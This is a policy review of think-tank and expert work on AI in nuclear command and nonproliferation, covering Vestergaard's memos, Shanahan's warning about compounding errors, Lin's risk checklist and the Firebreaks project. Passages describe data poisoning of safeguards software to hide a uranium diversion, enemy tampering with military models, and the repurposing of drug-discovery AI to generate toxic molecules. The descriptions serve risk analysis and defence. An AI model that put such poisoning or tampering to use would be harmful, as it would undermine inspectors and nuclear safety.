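Kim used open sources, including scientific papers, to study what AI research North Korea was doing and whether the military could use it. His *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (38 North, 2024) traces the official effort back to 2013, when the government set up an AI research institute under the bureau that guided its information industry. Rivalry and poor cooperation between agencies had held back earlier attempts to computerize the country. In 2021 the institute became part of a full ministry, which was meant to give the effort more authority. According to The Star's *North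 Korea's AI development raises concerns* (2024), North Korean scientists had studied AI for the response to Covid-19, nuclear reactor safety, government surveillance and wargaming simulations. Kim thought sanctions might have made it harder for the country to get AI hardware.

38 North published a second study, *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research*, in August 2024. It used SCOPUS, a large database of academic publications, to map the institutions that had collaborated on papers with North Korean AI researchers. Several Chinese universities near the North Korean border were especially active, including Harbin Institute of Technology. The University of Detroit Mercy and George Mason University's campus in South Korea also appeared on the map. Kim Il Sung University, Kim Chaek University of Technology and the National Academy of Science accounted for most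 of the contacts on the North Korean side.

Anyone with access to the database can repeat this method. The resulting map also gives officials a starting point for investigating how technical knowledge reaches North Korea despite sanctions. The map does not show what the co-authors exchanged. One paper may represent years of shared laboratory work, or a visiting student's work to which a professor added his name. The links to the two universities outside China could each involve very few people.

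A database of published papers also misses whatever the government keeps secret, which probably includes its most important military work. The wargaming research shows some military interest in AI, and the reactor research is about power plants or similar facilities. Neither covers how North Korea warns of an attack or sends a launch order, so readers would be mistaken to infer AI in nuclear command from a news report that mentions both "AI" and "nuclear".

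### A memo on AI and weapons of mass destruction

In 2025 Vestergaard brought AI closer to Stimson's original subject. Canada's foreign ministry commissioned a memo from her for a meeting of experts at Wilton Park, a British conference center. Canada was then chairing the Global Partnership, a G7-led program to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. At the three-day meeting, specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons discussed which new technologies might help or threaten nonproliferation (Wilton Park, 2025).

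*A Critical Juncture* (Vestergaard 2025) covers AI, synthetic biology, quantum technology and 3D printing. Vestergaard calls the memo a "preliminary horizon scan", a survey of early signs in many fields. She drew on journal articles, news reports and company announcements and collected no new data. Only her name appears on the memo, although Stimson elsewhere lists Richard Cupitt and others as co-authors.

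The memo is strongest on the data that safeguards depend on. Nuclear plants already use AI to predict equipment failures and spot anomalies, and similar software can adjust the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium. Vestergaard warns that someone could exploit this dependence by falsifying safeguards data or by "data poisoning", which means tampering with the examples a model learns from. For example, if an inspector uses software trained to recognize a plant's normal readings, a government planning to divert uranium could slip slightly abnormal readings into the training data for months beforehand. The software would then treat the diversion as normal. A supplier could also use AI to produce convincing test certificates for a counterfeit valve.

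Her answer is to "verify then trust", reversing the Cold War slogan "trust but verify". Inspectors would confirm that the data and devices were reliable before deciding whether a country had kept its commitments. Here she returns to the distributed ledger, which could record where a surveillance video or an AI output came from and who had handled it since. That would help an inspector who suspects that someone has swapped a file. The ledger has the same weakness as SLAFKA, though, because it can establish which camera made a video but not whether the camera was pointing at the right drum.

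Vestergaard also cites a more dramatic example from chemistry, an experiment in which researchers used MegaSyn, software for finding new medicines, to look for toxic molecules instead. It generated 40,000 in under six hours, including nerve agents. The experiment shows that some civilian tools can easily be turned to harmful purposes. But the software only predicted that the molecules would be toxic. Anyone wanting to use one as a poison would still have to choose it, get the ingredients, make it and keep it stable. Automated laboratories could lower some of these barriers, according to the memo, which doesn't estimate by how much.

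Vestergaard devotes one sentence to nuclear weapons systems, writing that opaque AI in them could lower the threshold for decisions, raise the risk of miscalculation and make escalation more likely. She gives no example or source and does not explain how this would happen. Klare had at least set out his reasoning in steps that a reader could dispute.

Her later remark about the human-in-the-loop rule is more useful. She observes that regulators often propose human oversight but seldom discuss where in a chain of decisions a person is most needed. The promises that nuclear-armed states have made also leave this out. She does not address it herself. Doing so for even one step, such as confirming a missile warning, would have required more detail about sensors, staff and the time available than a survey of four technologies has room for.

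Some of the general claims about AI rest on weak evidence. Vestergaard's figure that less than 3 percent of AI research concerns safety comes from an explanatory page by IBM. A reported 244 percent rise in digital forgeries comes from Entrust, which sells identity checks and so benefits from alarm about fraud. She also wrote that agentic AI, meaning systems that set and pursue goals, might be a decade away, although companies were already selling agents that carried out long computer tasks with little supervision. She acknowledged that agents for specific tasks existed, and may have meant a system that chooses its own goals, but an official reading quickly could have concluded that there was much more time to prepare than there was.

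In broad terms, the memo recommends that international organizations update weapons conventions and agree on vocabulary, technology companies design for safety, universities teach security awareness, and governments provide dedicated money. The shared vocabulary is the easiest of these to carry out, and it resembles the dictionary of terms that Klare had wanted the United States, Russia and China to write. For the other recommendations, the memo gives no amounts, deadlines or treaty clauses to change.

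It also concludes that the Global Partnership is "uniquely positioned" to lead the work. That may be right, since the partnership has two decades of experience and money to spend on projects. The conclusion also suited the government that chaired the partnership and commissioned the memo. Vestergaard had once been a senior policy adviser on Canada's Global Partnership program. Her background gave Stimson direct access to its officials and probably helped her write something they could use, but it made her a less detached judge of whether another body could do the job better.

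On 15 January 2026 Stimson published another memo by Vestergaard, *Harnessing AI to Move from Threat to Threat Reduction*. The previous memo had already suggested helpful uses of AI, such as analyzing what countries declare about their weapons-related activities and tracing the source of a biological attack. This work and the ledger project both treat new technology as a tool for arms control as well as a danger to it, unlike the Arms Control Association's 2023 report.

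### No AI program of its own

Stimson lists AI as a research area and, in a newer version of its website, as an "emerging issue" beside critical minerals and nuclear disruption. That version lists the Strategic Foresight Hub and the Cyber Program as programs, but not AI. The site's AI pages list no director for AI as a whole and no separate budget. Stimson's *AI Security* topic page shows most clearly how AI fits into the organization, because the first twelve pieces listed there in 2026 came from several programs.

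| Program or region | Pieces | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | 5 | Chinese influence operations, North Korea's uses of AI, fake content, South Korean cybersecurity, industrial AI |
| Cyber | 3 | The UN Security Council, deterrence, online scams (the last shared with Southeast Asia) |
| Strategic Foresight Hub | 2 | US democracy, women's jobs |
| Converging Technologies and Global Security | 1 | Vestergaard's 2025 memo |
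| Converging Technologies and the Foresight Hub together | 1 | Vestergaard's 2026 memo |

Only Vestergaard's two memos are mainly about weapons of mass destruction, and no title mentions nuclear command. Michael Barnhart's piece on North Korea covers military uses of AI along with cyber and economic ones. The list is a sample of recent work and may miss articles on South Asian Voices, another Stimson site, where AI in the Indian and Pakistani arsenals would be a natural subject. Stimson's events in mid-May 2026 also treated AI largely apart from nuclear issues. It scheduled one on AI in disaster relief, another on AI and the next generation, and a separate one on Iran's nuclear program.

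One advantage of this arrangement is that an author in the Korea programme knows the country before writing about its AI. Similarly, Allison Pytlak, who wrote about the Security Council in the AI era, came to cyber policy from multilateral disarmament work, according to the Stimson Center. The disadvantage is that nobody has the job of connecting AI work across the programmes. Someone who wanted Stimson's view on how much time an officer needs to check an AI-assisted warning would have to start with people hired for other purposes.

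Vestergaard's program is the closest thing Stimson has to a home for AI work. The Stimson Center's *Converging Technology and Global Security* lists AI first among the technologies it covers, followed by blockchain, 3D printing, genetic engineering and nuclear technology, but the projects it describes as under way are tests of distributed ledgers. The 2025 memo gives Vestergaard's title as senior fellow and director, while her later biography calls her project lead. This may be only a change of title.

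Her earlier departure gives some idea of how much such work depends on one person. In 2023 she was a vice president at DataTrails, a company that uses ledgers to establish trust in digital content, and kept only a nonresident fellowship in the two Stimson programs she had directed. Stimson's nuclear security work continued, with Christina McAllister and Braden Holt still producing its regular news roundups in the spring of 2025, but the ledger work seems to have slowed. The newest item at the top of the list in the Stimson Center's *SLAFKA Prototype* dates from November 2021, more than a year before she left, so the project may have been winding down already. She later returned to Stimson to head a new program, which included ledger testing.

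The fellowship depends more on Microsoft, an outside partner, than on a single author. Microsoft and Stimson can appoint new fellows each year, but departing fellows take most of their knowledge with them, and the project would need another sponsor if Microsoft lost interest. For AI and weapons, Stimson had Vestergaard, who had long experience of safeguards and good access to at least one government. The record of the ledger project suggests that much of the work would go with her if she left again.

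## 2024–2025: Outside experts write and speak on AI and nuclear command

Stimson could rehire Vestergaard when it wanted someone to work on AI and weapons. The Arms Control Association and Pugwash seem to have had no specialist on AI in nuclear command in 2024 and 2025, and they relied on outside experts for most of their technical content. The association published their articles in its journal, and Pugwash mainly invited them to speak.

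In January 2025, *Arms Control Today* published Herbert Lin's review of *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a book about AI and nuclear war. In the April issue, Yanliang Pan and Daihan Cheng argued that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could help reduce the risks from weapons of mass destruction. The September issue included a long article by Jack Shanahan, the general who had rejected the idea of automating nuclear launches.

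### Shanahan on errors that compound

Shanahan retired from the US Air Force in 2020 after 36 years. He had set up and led Project Maven, the Pentagon's first operational AI program, which applied AI to intelligence, and had then become the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Unlike Klare, who had studied military AI from outside, mostly through budgets, testimony and other analysts' work, Shanahan had been responsible for putting it into service. He expected armed forces to use much more of it.

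Shanahan starts with definitions. US doctrine divides what most writers call NC3 into two parts. Nuclear command and control, or NC2, is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons. NC3, in this narrower sense, is the means of exercising it: the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people. NC2 has five functions:

- *force management*: assigning, training, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces
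- *planning*: writing and revising plans for using the weapons
- *situation monitoring*: collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events
- *decision-making*: assessing, reviewing and consulting about nuclear use
- *force direction*: carrying out a decision to launch, stop, disable or destroy weapons

The distinction affects what a promise about AI covers. A government could keep AI out of its launch communications while its planners used AI to prepare the president's options. Even together, the two definitions leave out a great deal. Shanahan writes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that many other networks and sensors across the armed services feed into them or could.

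Shanahan's main argument is that errors can spread when many of these systems use AI at once. A flawed model, or one that an enemy has tampered with, produces an error, other systems take it in as data, and people under stress trust the result. He gives no worked example, but image software might, for instance, mistake a column of fuel trucks for missile launchers leaving their base. A second program, which summarizes the day's intelligence, would then report unusual missile activity, and a third would raise its estimate of the chance of an attack. An officer would see three warnings that all came from one mistake.

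A hypothetical example shows how misleading this could be. If three independent programs each gave a false warning one time in a hundred, all three would do so together one time in a million. If the second and third programs repeat whatever the first one reports, all three would give a false warning together one time in a hundred, or ten thousand times as often. An officer who assumes the programs are independent will be far too confident. Shanahan calls this "false confidence" and thinks it is less well understood than the danger of a computer launching missiles by itself.

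In 2020, Klare had worried about data from a conventional battle flowing into nuclear warning computers. Shanahan adds that AI may have shaped the data before they arrive and that nuclear decision-makers may not know it. A ban on AI inside NC3 would not prevent this. He also discusses tools that Klare's articles did not cover. A staff officer might use a language model to outline a problem, and the text could end up in a nuclear planning document without being marked as AI-generated. AI agents worry him more. He points out that enforcing a list of things an agent must never do is harder than directing it to a specific task.

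Shanahan never goes through his five functions one by one, but his remarks add up to a fairly clear set of positions.

| Use of AI | Shanahan's position |
|---|---|
| Warhead design, weapon safety and security, scientific research | Allow; high value and little risk in many cases |
| Sensors, intelligence systems and conventional weapons that may influence nuclear decisions | Expect it, but study the effects and brief leaders on them |
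| Language models in intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions | Do not trust today's models; disclose any use of generative AI |
| AI agents in nuclear command systems | Only within strict limits set by people, "if ever" |
| Authorizing or carrying out a launch | Never |

He most readily approves of uses that are largely outside nuclear command. He says less about planning or force management, where the choices are harder, and he cites no case of military AI systems producing a chain of errors like the one he fears. He concedes that nobody appears to have fielded a system that truly teaches itself. His argument is still plausible, because errors do spread between connected computers. It is a reason to investigate the danger, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is.

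His main remedy is for military and intelligence leaders to commission studies, with help from companies and universities, that map AI's possible influences from the most likely to the most dangerous. This will be difficult because, as he notes, no existing model or simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear enterprise in a crisis, and wargames are useful but insufficient. The disclosure rule would be much easier to start. Analysts could mark every paragraph drafted with a language model so that officers would know to check the sources. However, the rule would not cover a model built into a sensor, and a mark would not tell officers how much to discount a paragraph.

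Shanahan also wants leaders of nuclear-armed states to publicly affirm human control. He cites General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US nuclear forces, who told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. But Cotton also promised to use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", and Shanahan himself thinks much faster nuclear decisions would probably do more harm than good. Cotton's statement is more reassuring about who would decide than about how much time that person would have.

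In an endnote, he observes that the 2022 promise by France, the United Kingdom and the United States does not mention AI. The US State Department put the same promise into the draft of its declaration on responsible military AI, then published a final version with no reference to nuclear weapons. In another endnote, he warns that the opposite of automation bias, a habit of dismissing a machine's output in favor of gut instinct, could be just as disastrous. Petrov's story makes that danger easy to forget, because the machine he doubted was wrong.

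In November, Kimball (2025), a member of the association's staff, cited the article for Shanahan's warning about false confidence. Kimball's essay was about *A House of Dynamite*, a film about the 18 minutes before a nuclear missile hits the United States. In the same paragraph as the citation, he wrote that some nuclear-armed states were already adding AI tools to their command and warning systems. Shanahan had found no evidence that any of them intended to put AI directly into NC3. The two statements are compatible if Kimball meant narrow tools at the edges of those systems, but he did not say so, and the article in his endnote is more cautious.

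In December the journal published an article by José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender on the "transparency paradox". *Arms Control Today* states that opinions in its pages belong to the authors and not to the association, so neither his article nor Shanahan's commits the association to a position. Openness about AI in nuclear command poses a dilemma. Shanahan thought the mere perception that a country was handing nuclear functions to AI could be destabilizing, which is a reason for governments to publish their policies, as the UN General Assembly urged that month. But if a government names its warning software and data sources, an enemy learns what to falsify, and if it offers only a general assurance, rivals have little reason to believe it. Governments could perhaps publish the rules, such as which judgments an officer must make and how many minutes the officer must have, and keep the software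 secret.

### Students and Nobel laureates

Most of Pugwash's guests in 2024 were early in their careers. Student/Young Pugwash, a British group for students and people under 30, devoted its annual conference, held at King's College London on 27 January, to AI, peace and security. According to Peace News, four experts spoke first, on the political, legal, ethical and technical issues. They came from King's, Amnesty International, Drone Wars UK and the consultancy Careful Industries. Students and young professionals from several countries then presented their own work, much of it on AI and nuclear weapons.

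One of them, Jingjie He, said that AI can help satellites monitor compliance with a treaty, but that a country that wants to cheat can use "counter-AI tactics", such as the data poisoning that Vestergaard warned about the following year. Joel Christoph, a doctoral student in economics, was more hopeful and suggested that AI could improve verification and help diplomats by predicting events.

Neither of these talks became an essay in Gill and Street's *AI: Implications for Peace and Security*, the collection that followed the conference. Its five essays cover nuclear energy, exaggerated claims about AI, European diplomacy, nuclear deterrence and defense start-ups. Only Mariam Mumladze's, on deterrence, is mainly about AI and nuclear weapons. She relies on a 2020 RAND wargame report, which found that escalation became harder to control when machines made the main decisions. She wants governments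 to reject automatic launch systems, keep nuclear warheads off uncrewed vehicles and regulate observable behavior.

It is sensible to regulate observable behavior, since an outsider can see a warhead loaded on a drone more easily than a line of code. Mumladze is less convincing on enforcement. She proposes on-site inspections modeled on the US–Soviet SALT agreements of the 1970s, but those agreements relied on each side's satellites and other remote sensors, not inspectors. Even with inspectors, she would need to answer Lin's objection that nobody can tell what a computer does without seeing its code. The essay shows what a capable newcomer could learn from published sources, but an official would find little in it that specialists had not already written.

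In his essay, Mahmoud Javadi recalls that reporters expected Presidents Biden and Xi to announce a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads when they met in November 2023, but the official statement mentioned only talks on the risks of advanced AI. The two presidents did not make their statement on human control until a year later, which suggests that even this modest sentence took some negotiating.

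In January 2025 Pugwash moved from student speakers to some of the best-known people in the field, with a webinar held jointly with two other winners of the Nobel Peace Prize, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). Pugwash's *Autonomous Armageddon* lists among the speakers Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, and Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture. The leaders of IPPNW and ICAN also spoke, as did a representative of Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organization of atomic bomb survivors. Pugwash secretary general Karen Hallberg moderated.

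Hinton and Leahy could explain advanced AI with authority, but neither specializes in nuclear command. Their presence probably drew people who would not read a journal article on the subject. Pugwash posted the recording with a list of speakers but no written summary, so anyone who wants to use an argument from the webinar has to find it in the video.

IPPNW has called in writing on all nine nuclear-armed states not to integrate AI into nuclear command and control, arguing that people have prevented catastrophe in the past by disregarding protocol. The demand is clear enough for a campaign, but taken literally it would also forbid software that predicts when a communications relay will fail, since maintenance is part of force management. The governments that already use such tools are unlikely to give them up, and it is hard to see how doing so would make them safer.

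### Lin's four principles

Lin took up this problem of scope at the 63rd Pugwash Conference in November 2025. Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes two extremes: using a spell-checker for emails at US Strategic Command, which is harmless, and giving ChatGPT the launch codes. He wanted a way to judge everything in between, and offered four principles:

1. People are the most essential element of nuclear command.
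2. Nobody can assess AI in nuclear weapons systems in isolation from the rest of a country's forces and policies.
3. Countries are unlikely to reach verifiable agreements on AI in nuclear command.
4. Each country can reduce the risks of its own use of AI.

On the first, he repeated his objection to the human-in-the-loop rule and asked what the rule is worth if the president sees only screens driven by a chatbot.

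The second principle means that the same software can be safer in one country than in another. Lin would ask whether a country's missiles can survive an attack, whether it plans to strike first, and whether officers may launch if they lose contact with the leadership. Horowitz (2026) later reached a compatible conclusion in the *Texas National Security Review*, arguing that the more confident states are that they can retaliate after an attack, the less likely they are to integrate AI in ways that speed up escalation. This also helps fill the gap in Klare's argument about short warning times.

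Lin's example for the second principle is Aegis, the US Navy's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In February 2008 the USS *Lake Erie*, a cruiser (Lin calls it a destroyer), used Aegis to destroy a failing US satellite with an SM-3, an interceptor built to hit ballistic missiles. The Navy changed the software and added instruments but did not modify the missile. Lockheed Martin is now integrating AI into Aegis. Lin can imagine a Chinese early-warning satellite detecting an AI-directed SM-3 launch and China taking the launch for an attack on satellites.

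The case supports the principle in one respect, because a review limited to nuclear command would miss this route to war. Aegis is not part of NC3, so governments' promises about human control over nuclear decisions do not cover it. Lin notes that no political commitment requires a human in the loop for antisatellite weapons.

But AI contributes less to the danger than the example implies. An SM-3 launch looks the same from space whether an officer or a computer fires it. AI would add to the danger only if it led to more launches, or to launches so fast that nobody could telephone Beijing to explain. The satellite destroyed in 2008 was also only roughly 250 kilometers up, while satellites that watch for missile launches mostly orbit at about 36,000 kilometers, far out of the interceptor's reach. An SM-3 could threaten the lower satellites that photograph ships and bases. Losing those would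 alarm China but would not keep it from detecting a nuclear attack. The escalation Lin describes is possible, but it would take more mistakes than his slide suggests.

### A checklist, and what it does with missile warning

Lin's fourth principle is the most practical. He names six conditions that each lower the risk of using AI, and gives an initial rating of all five command functions. He calls the ratings a "strawman" for others to criticize.

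| Condition | Force management | Situation monitoring | Planning | Decision-making | Force direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stakes are relatively low | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Businesses use AI for the same thing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but | Yes |
| A person has time to review the output | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Facts can show whether the output is right | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | No | Yes |
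| Operators can separate the AI from the rest of the system | Yes | Depends | Sometimes | No | No |
| Someone can limit the worst effects of a failure | Yes | Depends | Yes | No | No |
| Lin's count | 6 | About 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Predictive maintenance does well on the checklist because a wrong forecast wastes a spare part, companies already make such forecasts, and a mechanic can inspect the equipment. Advising a president during an attack meets almost none of the checklist's conditions. These results match common sense, which is modest support for the checklist.

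Situation monitoring is a harder case because it covers two very different jobs. Lin's "yes" for time to review fits an analyst who uses AI to count submarines in port and may have days to check the pictures, but it doesn't fit an officer who receives a missile warning and has minutes.

On one reading, software merging early-warning data on the day in 1979 when the training tape was loaded would have securely met only one or two of Lin's conditions, well below the four or so that he gives to situation monitoring as a whole. The stakes were extremely high, and the officers had little time. Businesses also merge sensor data, but none has experience with a nuclear attack. Facts could in principle have settled whether the attack was real, but by Lin's own account the software would not have had those facts. Operators could have switched the AI off without losing all warning only if an older system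 was running alongside it. An independent monitor could have limited the damage only if someone had set one up beforehand.

The checklist therefore works better on a single program than on a whole function. Counting the conditions a system meets can also mislead, because a system might meet five and still be unacceptable because it fails the sixth. Lin does not say how many conditions are enough, and he told his audience that the checklist is a starting point for discussion.

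Lin is also cautious about AI in missile warning because he expects it to bring only marginal benefits there. Physics limits what the sensors can detect, and software cannot make a radar see past the horizon or a satellite detect a missile before its engine fires. He is more optimistic about using AI to combine large amounts of varied information for general monitoring. If he is right, AI in missile warning offers a small gain for a large risk. Klare had argued that the software would lack real attacks to learn from. Better simulations might solve that problem, but they would not remove the physical limits Lin describes.

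Lin's third principle leads him to propose banning weapons that shorten the time leaders have to decide, rather than limiting AI itself. Besides the difficulty of verification, he thinks civilian companies drive too much of the technology for governments to control it by treaty, and that Russian and Western experts mean different things by AI. His candidates for a ban are antisatellite weapons, weapons that strike the ground from space, and submarine missiles flown on low, flat paths to arrive sooner. Other countries can observe tests of these weapons, but not a change in software. The bans would still be hard to negotiate, and Lin claims only that they "may" reduce the pressure to use AI.

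### What survived the conference

*Working Group 6 Report*, by Olivia Ibbotson and Matteo Bordin, records the conference's discussion of emerging technologies. It covers AI and nuclear weapons, quantum technology, weapons in space, and chemical and biological weapons. The group made three recommendations on AI: experts should understand the different kinds of AI and their nuclear uses before calling for standards, there should be a definition of human control that can vary with the application, and policymakers should work more closely with the program managers who run technical projects.

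The recommendation about program managers is the most original. Lin had told the conference that senior officials should set much of the policy on AI, but that AI is more likely to enter the nuclear enterprise through individual programs. For example, a manager replacing an old radar display may choose a product that contains a trained model without thinking of the choice as nuclear policy. Klare had addressed his proposals to presidents, diplomats and Congress, who might not hear about the new display.

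The report leaves out Lin's six conditions, his ratings and the Aegis case. Ibbotson and Bordin ask what a human in the loop "exactly" entails but record no answer. The session on space recommended a ban on antisatellite missiles to keep war out of space, and the report does not connect this with Lin's argument about decision time. A reader has to compare the report with the slides to see that Lin's session arrived at the same measure.

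The slides are a weak substitute for a paper. Under decision-making, Lin answers the question about commercial use with "Yes, but", and presumably explained the "but" aloud. He reused several slides from a lecture he had given in October, and he had published *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* in June. The presentation clearly summarized his existing work for Pugwash and let him argue with an international audience. Pugwash meetings are held for such arguments, but its brief report records very little of them.

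Klare had called for strict limits on automated decision support without saying what they should be. At the end of 2025, a congressional aide who wanted to specify those limits could have turned Shanahan's disclosure rule into a sentence of legislation and sent Lin's six conditions to a program manager as questions. Shanahan's rule was in an article with 22 endnotes, and Lin's conditions were in a slide deck on Pugwash's website. Shanahan's article also had an editor and a publisher with a reason to keep promoting it. In August 2026, Kimball's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* cited the article again and announced that Shanahan would return in September to brief a policy audience in Washington.

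## 2026: The Firebreaks project and the Arms Control Association's proposals

Shanahan gave his Washington briefing on 11 September 2026, and the association posted it as *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026). Its full title closely follows the subtitle of Firebreaks, a project the association runs with two partners. A *firebreak*, named after the strip cleared to stop a forest fire from spreading, is a technical or procedural barrier in nuclear command that stops an AI error from leading to nuclear escalation. Klare had proposed similar "circuit breakers" without working out the details, which the Firebreaks partners want to supply.

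### What the project plans to do

The two partners are the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and the European Leadership Network, which had already worked with the association on the workshops behind Bugos's 2023 report. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funds the project. The short notice in the Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks* presents the project as a response to Carnegie's call for ways to reduce the nuclear dangers that new technology creates.

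The fullest description of the project is the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*. The partners write that analysts have spent a decade exploring how AI could cause accidental escalation, but that specific remedies have been "tentative and scattershot". They attribute this partly to the novelty of military AI and the secrecy of nuclear operations. The criticism is fair to Klare but less fair to Lin and Shanahan, whose proposals were more specific.

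The partners first bring together scholars of AI policy and nuclear operations to write a list of specific policy options. They then test these options for the United States, partly through tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis and say what they would do at each point. Finally, they ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the same policies would work there. Xiaodon Liang, a senior policy analyst at the association, coordinates the project, and the European network mainly helps to extend it beyond the United States. The partners do not say who will run the exercises, and they do not give the Berkeley lab a separate task.

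The exercises could show how officers would use such software, but a tabletop discussion may be too easy a test. Nuclear officers could misjudge how much they would trust a machine, as the pilots in the engine-fire study did. The partners would learn more if participants had to act on the output of working software under time pressure, without knowing which outputs were false.

The check abroad matters because a firebreak that suits the United States may be useless elsewhere. For instance, a rule that satellites and radars must both confirm an attack is of little use to a country without satellites that can detect a launch. The European network is well placed to find specialists on the British and French arsenals. The extent of its contacts in India, Pakistan and China is less clear, and none of the partners is based in Asia.

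By December 2026 the partners had apparently not published the menu, which both project descriptions say is still to come, but the association had published several items on the same subject. An August page in its events section is titled *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), Shanahan's remarks followed in September, and the November issue of the journal carried a feature, *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), subtitled "Making Human Control Operational". These may be early results of the project, but none has "Firebreaks" in its title.

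### Why a human in the loop is not enough

The project's partners accept the human-in-the-loop rule and call the US legislation of 2024 a necessary step. According to the European Leadership Network, they object that the policy is abstract and cannot prevent every kind of accident AI might cause. Kimball made the same point in almost the same words on 14 July, in his speech to an assembly of Nobel laureates in Italy.

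Kimball listed several ways things could go wrong even while a person holds the authority to launch. Klare and Shanahan had already raised some of them, such as tampering and the entanglement of nuclear with conventional systems. Kimball added that speed can erode human oversight of plans as well as decisions, so that a president ends up choosing among options nobody has examined properly. He also warned that someone could misconfigure software meant mainly for conventional forces and cause a nuclear launch that nobody had decided on. He gave no example of this, and the human chain of command ought to make it unlikely.

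In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, his September editorial in the association's journal, Kimball (2026) also complained that the nuclear-armed states have not held sustained talks about how each would apply the rule.

### A crisis in which a person decides

The rule may require little, as a hypothetical crisis shows. Suppose the United States is fighting a conventional war with a nuclear-armed rival whose long-range missiles would take 30 minutes to arrive. A technician has been testing new warning software with a recording of a simulated attack, like the 1979 training tape, and has left the recording connected to the live system.

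| Step and minute | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, 0 | Treats the recording as real and reports 40 missiles with 97 percent confidence | Operators look at one combined map, see nothing wrong with it and pass on the warning |
| Assessment, 4 | A language model turns the map into a report of "unusual missile activity"; a third program puts the chance of a nuclear attack at 90 percent | The officer judging the warning sees three signs of attack and confirms it |
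| Options, 8 | Ranks possible responses by how many US missiles would survive; waiting comes last | An aide reads the top three to the president |
| Decision, 14 | Nothing | The president asks whether the computers are sure, hears that three systems agree and chooses the first option |
| Launch order, 16 | Nothing | Officers authenticate the order and carry it out |

Half an hour after the warning, no missile has hit the United States. By then its own are on their way.

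Everyone in this story obeys the human-in-the-loop rule, but nobody has meaningful human control. The president makes the decision Biden and Xi wanted a human to make, and the officers take the "positive human actions" that Congress asked for. The 2022 promise to keep people involved in "informing" decisions is arguably kept too, since operators and an officer handle the warning. But they have no independent information, and the ranking hides the safest choice from the president.

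A firebreak between the warning and its confirmation would have stopped the error. Before any officer could call an attack confirmed, a crew at a satellite ground station would have to read its own sensor data, without merging software, and report by voice. Forty rocket engines give off a great deal of heat. The crew would have seen none, and the warning would have gone no further than minute four or five. A radar crew could not have checked the warning that early because missiles from another continent would still have been below its horizon. The individual sensor sites provided this check in 1979, when officers concluded that the alarm was false because the sites had detected nothing.

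To maintain this barrier, the station must keep its separate display, and its crew must practice reading it, even after the merged map makes both seem redundant. A military that adopts a tool like Pathfinder and then retires the old screens removes its firebreak. The barrier would not have helped if a hacker had altered the satellite data before it reached the ground station, because the crew would have seen the same false attack as everyone else.

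A simpler technical fix would be to label every training recording and program the live system to reject anything with that label. This would have stopped this error immediately, but it would not catch a faulty sensor or an unlabeled file, and the satellite crew might catch both.

The firebreaks Kimball defined in July would not have helped in this crisis, because they were automated barriers to prevent escalation "without human approval" and a human had given approval. In September he wrote more broadly of disallowing "AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation". That wording could cover a false warning that a person accepts, though he left the details to technical talks between governments.

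### Kimball's proposals

Kimball's specific proposals go further than Klare's, particularly those from July, which include two examples of what the barriers should do. He mostly addresses them to "nuclear-armed states" and says little about checking compliance, so much of the following table is an inference from how governments work.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | How anyone could check |
|---|---|---|
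| Keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority | The defense ministry of each nuclear-armed state; in the United States, Congress could require it by law | Domestic inspectors with clearances could trace the connections; a rival could not |
| Use no AI to select nuclear targets, in war plans or during a war | National leaders, through their guidance to war planners | Auditors could examine planning records and software; a rival would see nothing |
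| Report regularly to a standing group of government experts | UN members to create the group, nuclear-armed states to report | Anyone could see whether a report arrived, but not whether it was complete |
| Conduct independent audits of AI in nuclear operations | Governments or legislatures, by appointing auditors with access to secrets | The auditors are the check; the public would probably see a summary |
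| Give up postures of prompt retaliation | National leaders, then the officers who write plans and train crews | Rivals could see some physical changes, such as the removal of missiles from silos, but not a change of orders |

Physical disconnection means that the warning software has no cable or radio link through which to send a launch order, so a person has to pass on its information. This would prevent the disaster people usually imagine, and it would probably require little change today, because every known system already relies on a human chain of command. It would have made no difference in the invented crisis, because people passed on the error by telephone.

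A ban on AI in target selection would have removed the ranked list, and an adviser might then have mentioned waiting. But the president would still have received the false warning and could have made the same choice from options on paper. The ban would also be hard to define. It would presumably permit software that finds a flight path to a target someone has already chosen, but it is unclear whether it would permit a program that searches satellite pictures for missile bases and produces the list from which planners choose.

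Kimball's reporting proposal builds on Resolution 80/23. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, so an expert group with the power to question those states seems unlikely any time soon. As a more modest start, the United States and Russia could report which kinds of tools they use. Both already addressed human control in their reports to the 2026 NPT review conference, but the passages Kimball quotes state a principle without naming any tools.

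In the September editorial, Kimball calls for independent audits to ensure that militaries follow "best practices", but he does not name an auditor. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which reviews weapons programs for Congress, would be an obvious candidate. It could check whether the satellite crew still has its own display and how often the crew uses it. However, an audit's value depends on the standard it applies, and nobody has yet agreed on best practices for AI in nuclear command. A finished Firebreaks menu could provide them.

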